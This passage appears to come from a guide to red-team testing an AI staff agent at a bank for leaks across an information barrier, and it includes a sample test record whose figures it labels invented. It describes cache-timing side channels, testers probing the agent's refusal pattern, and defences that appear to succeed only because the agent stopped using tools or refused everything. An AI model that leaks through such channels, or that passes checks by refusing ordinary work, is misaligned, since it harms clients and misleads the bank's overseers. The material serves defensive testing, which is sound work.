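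### Recording the cost

A barrier that blocks everything passes every leak test, so Dongol recommends checking task completion separately. The simplest way is to run the same ordinary tasks with the barrier on and off, and count those the agent finishes only with the barrier off. Gupta and colleagues found that moving from one agent with all the data to a separate agent for each user cut the share of tasks completed correctly from 83% to 71% with Claude Fable 5.1, and from 76% to 42% with GPT-6 Astra.

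The tester should check how the safe runs ended. Bounite and Iklassov examined one defence on the agent where it had its largest effect. In 69% of the attacks the defence stopped, the agent used no tool at all, and the benchmark counted these runs as successes for the defence. They also found a reported attack rate of 0% for runs in which the server had rejected every request. The tester should treat a run that fails for reasons unrelated to the defence as inconclusive and replace it.

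The record should include the typical waiting time and the longest 5% of waits, since people remember the worst delays. Zhou and Zhang would also record how often the agent interrupts users for approval, and count forbidden actions that are blocked separately from permitted actions that are rejected by mistake.

Laboratory tests won't reveal staff workarounds, because the bankers in them are invented and have no deadlines. A real banker might email a file to a personal account to save ten minutes, which opens a path that isn't on the map. The bank has to look for workarounds in a pilot, by counting shared logins, requests for exceptions, deal papers that staff paste in by hand, and people who stop using the agent.

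### When to test again

The approver should set the conditions for retesting before the agent goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that a change is minor. Testers should repeat the whole test after a new model or model update. For a new tool or shared service, they should draw a new map, place canaries in the new location and run matched pairs for that path. After a real leak, they should restart the count of clean runs from zero.

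Some changes happen without notice. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool can begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The way a provider schedules requests can also affect test results. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 342 results switched between leak and no leak, and the overall verdict changed for one of the 48 pairings. The approval should therefore expire after a few months even if nothing seems to have changed. Until then, the bank can leave some canaries in place, search for them every night, and occasionally stage a leak to check that the search still works.

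### A sample test record

This record is for the agent from the opening section, which helps the merger team in the morning and a trader in the afternoon. The bank has since given each department separate runs, permissions and memory. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Barrier | No live takeover, and nothing from which a trader could infer one, may reach the trading desk through the staff agent |
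| Version | One model version, one version of the agent software and 14 tools, with settings frozen for the test |
| Shared systems | Model account, prompt cache, search index, room calendar, logs |
| Above the barrier | Three executives, the risk manager who sets trading limits, and the agent that schedules work for both departments |
| Canaries | 12 invented takeovers, each in a different location. The search found one in a trader's results, copied from an unlabelled calendar entry. The bank labelled the calendar and rebuilt the index |
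| Matched pairs | Observer right in 118 of 200 pairs (59%), because replies came faster when the merger team had used the shared cache. With separate caches: 103 of 200 (51.5%, 95% interval 45–58%) |
| Attack | Two testers, five days. They found that the agent refused to discuss only companies with live deals. It now gives the same answer for every company, and a second attempt failed |
| Positive controls | Open deal folder: found in 20 of 20 runs. Deliberate leaks in paraphrase: found in 40 of 50 (80%) |
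| Clean runs | After all fixes, 300 different trader tasks, each about a company with a planted deal: no leaks found |
| Upper bound | 3 / (300 × 0.8) = 1.25% of runs about a company with a live deal |
| Expected use | 10,000 trader runs a day, about 200 of them on such companies: up to 2.5 leaks a day |
| Cost | Of 200 ordinary tasks, the agent finished 184 without the barrier and 169 with it. Typical wait rose from 4 to 6 seconds. Workarounds: count during pilot |
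| Decision | Refused for the whole desk. Approved for a pilot of 20 working days at 200 runs a day, about four of them on live deals, which allows up to about one leak in total. The agent may not place trades |
| Retest | Any new model, tool, shared service or permission; any canary found; otherwise in three months |
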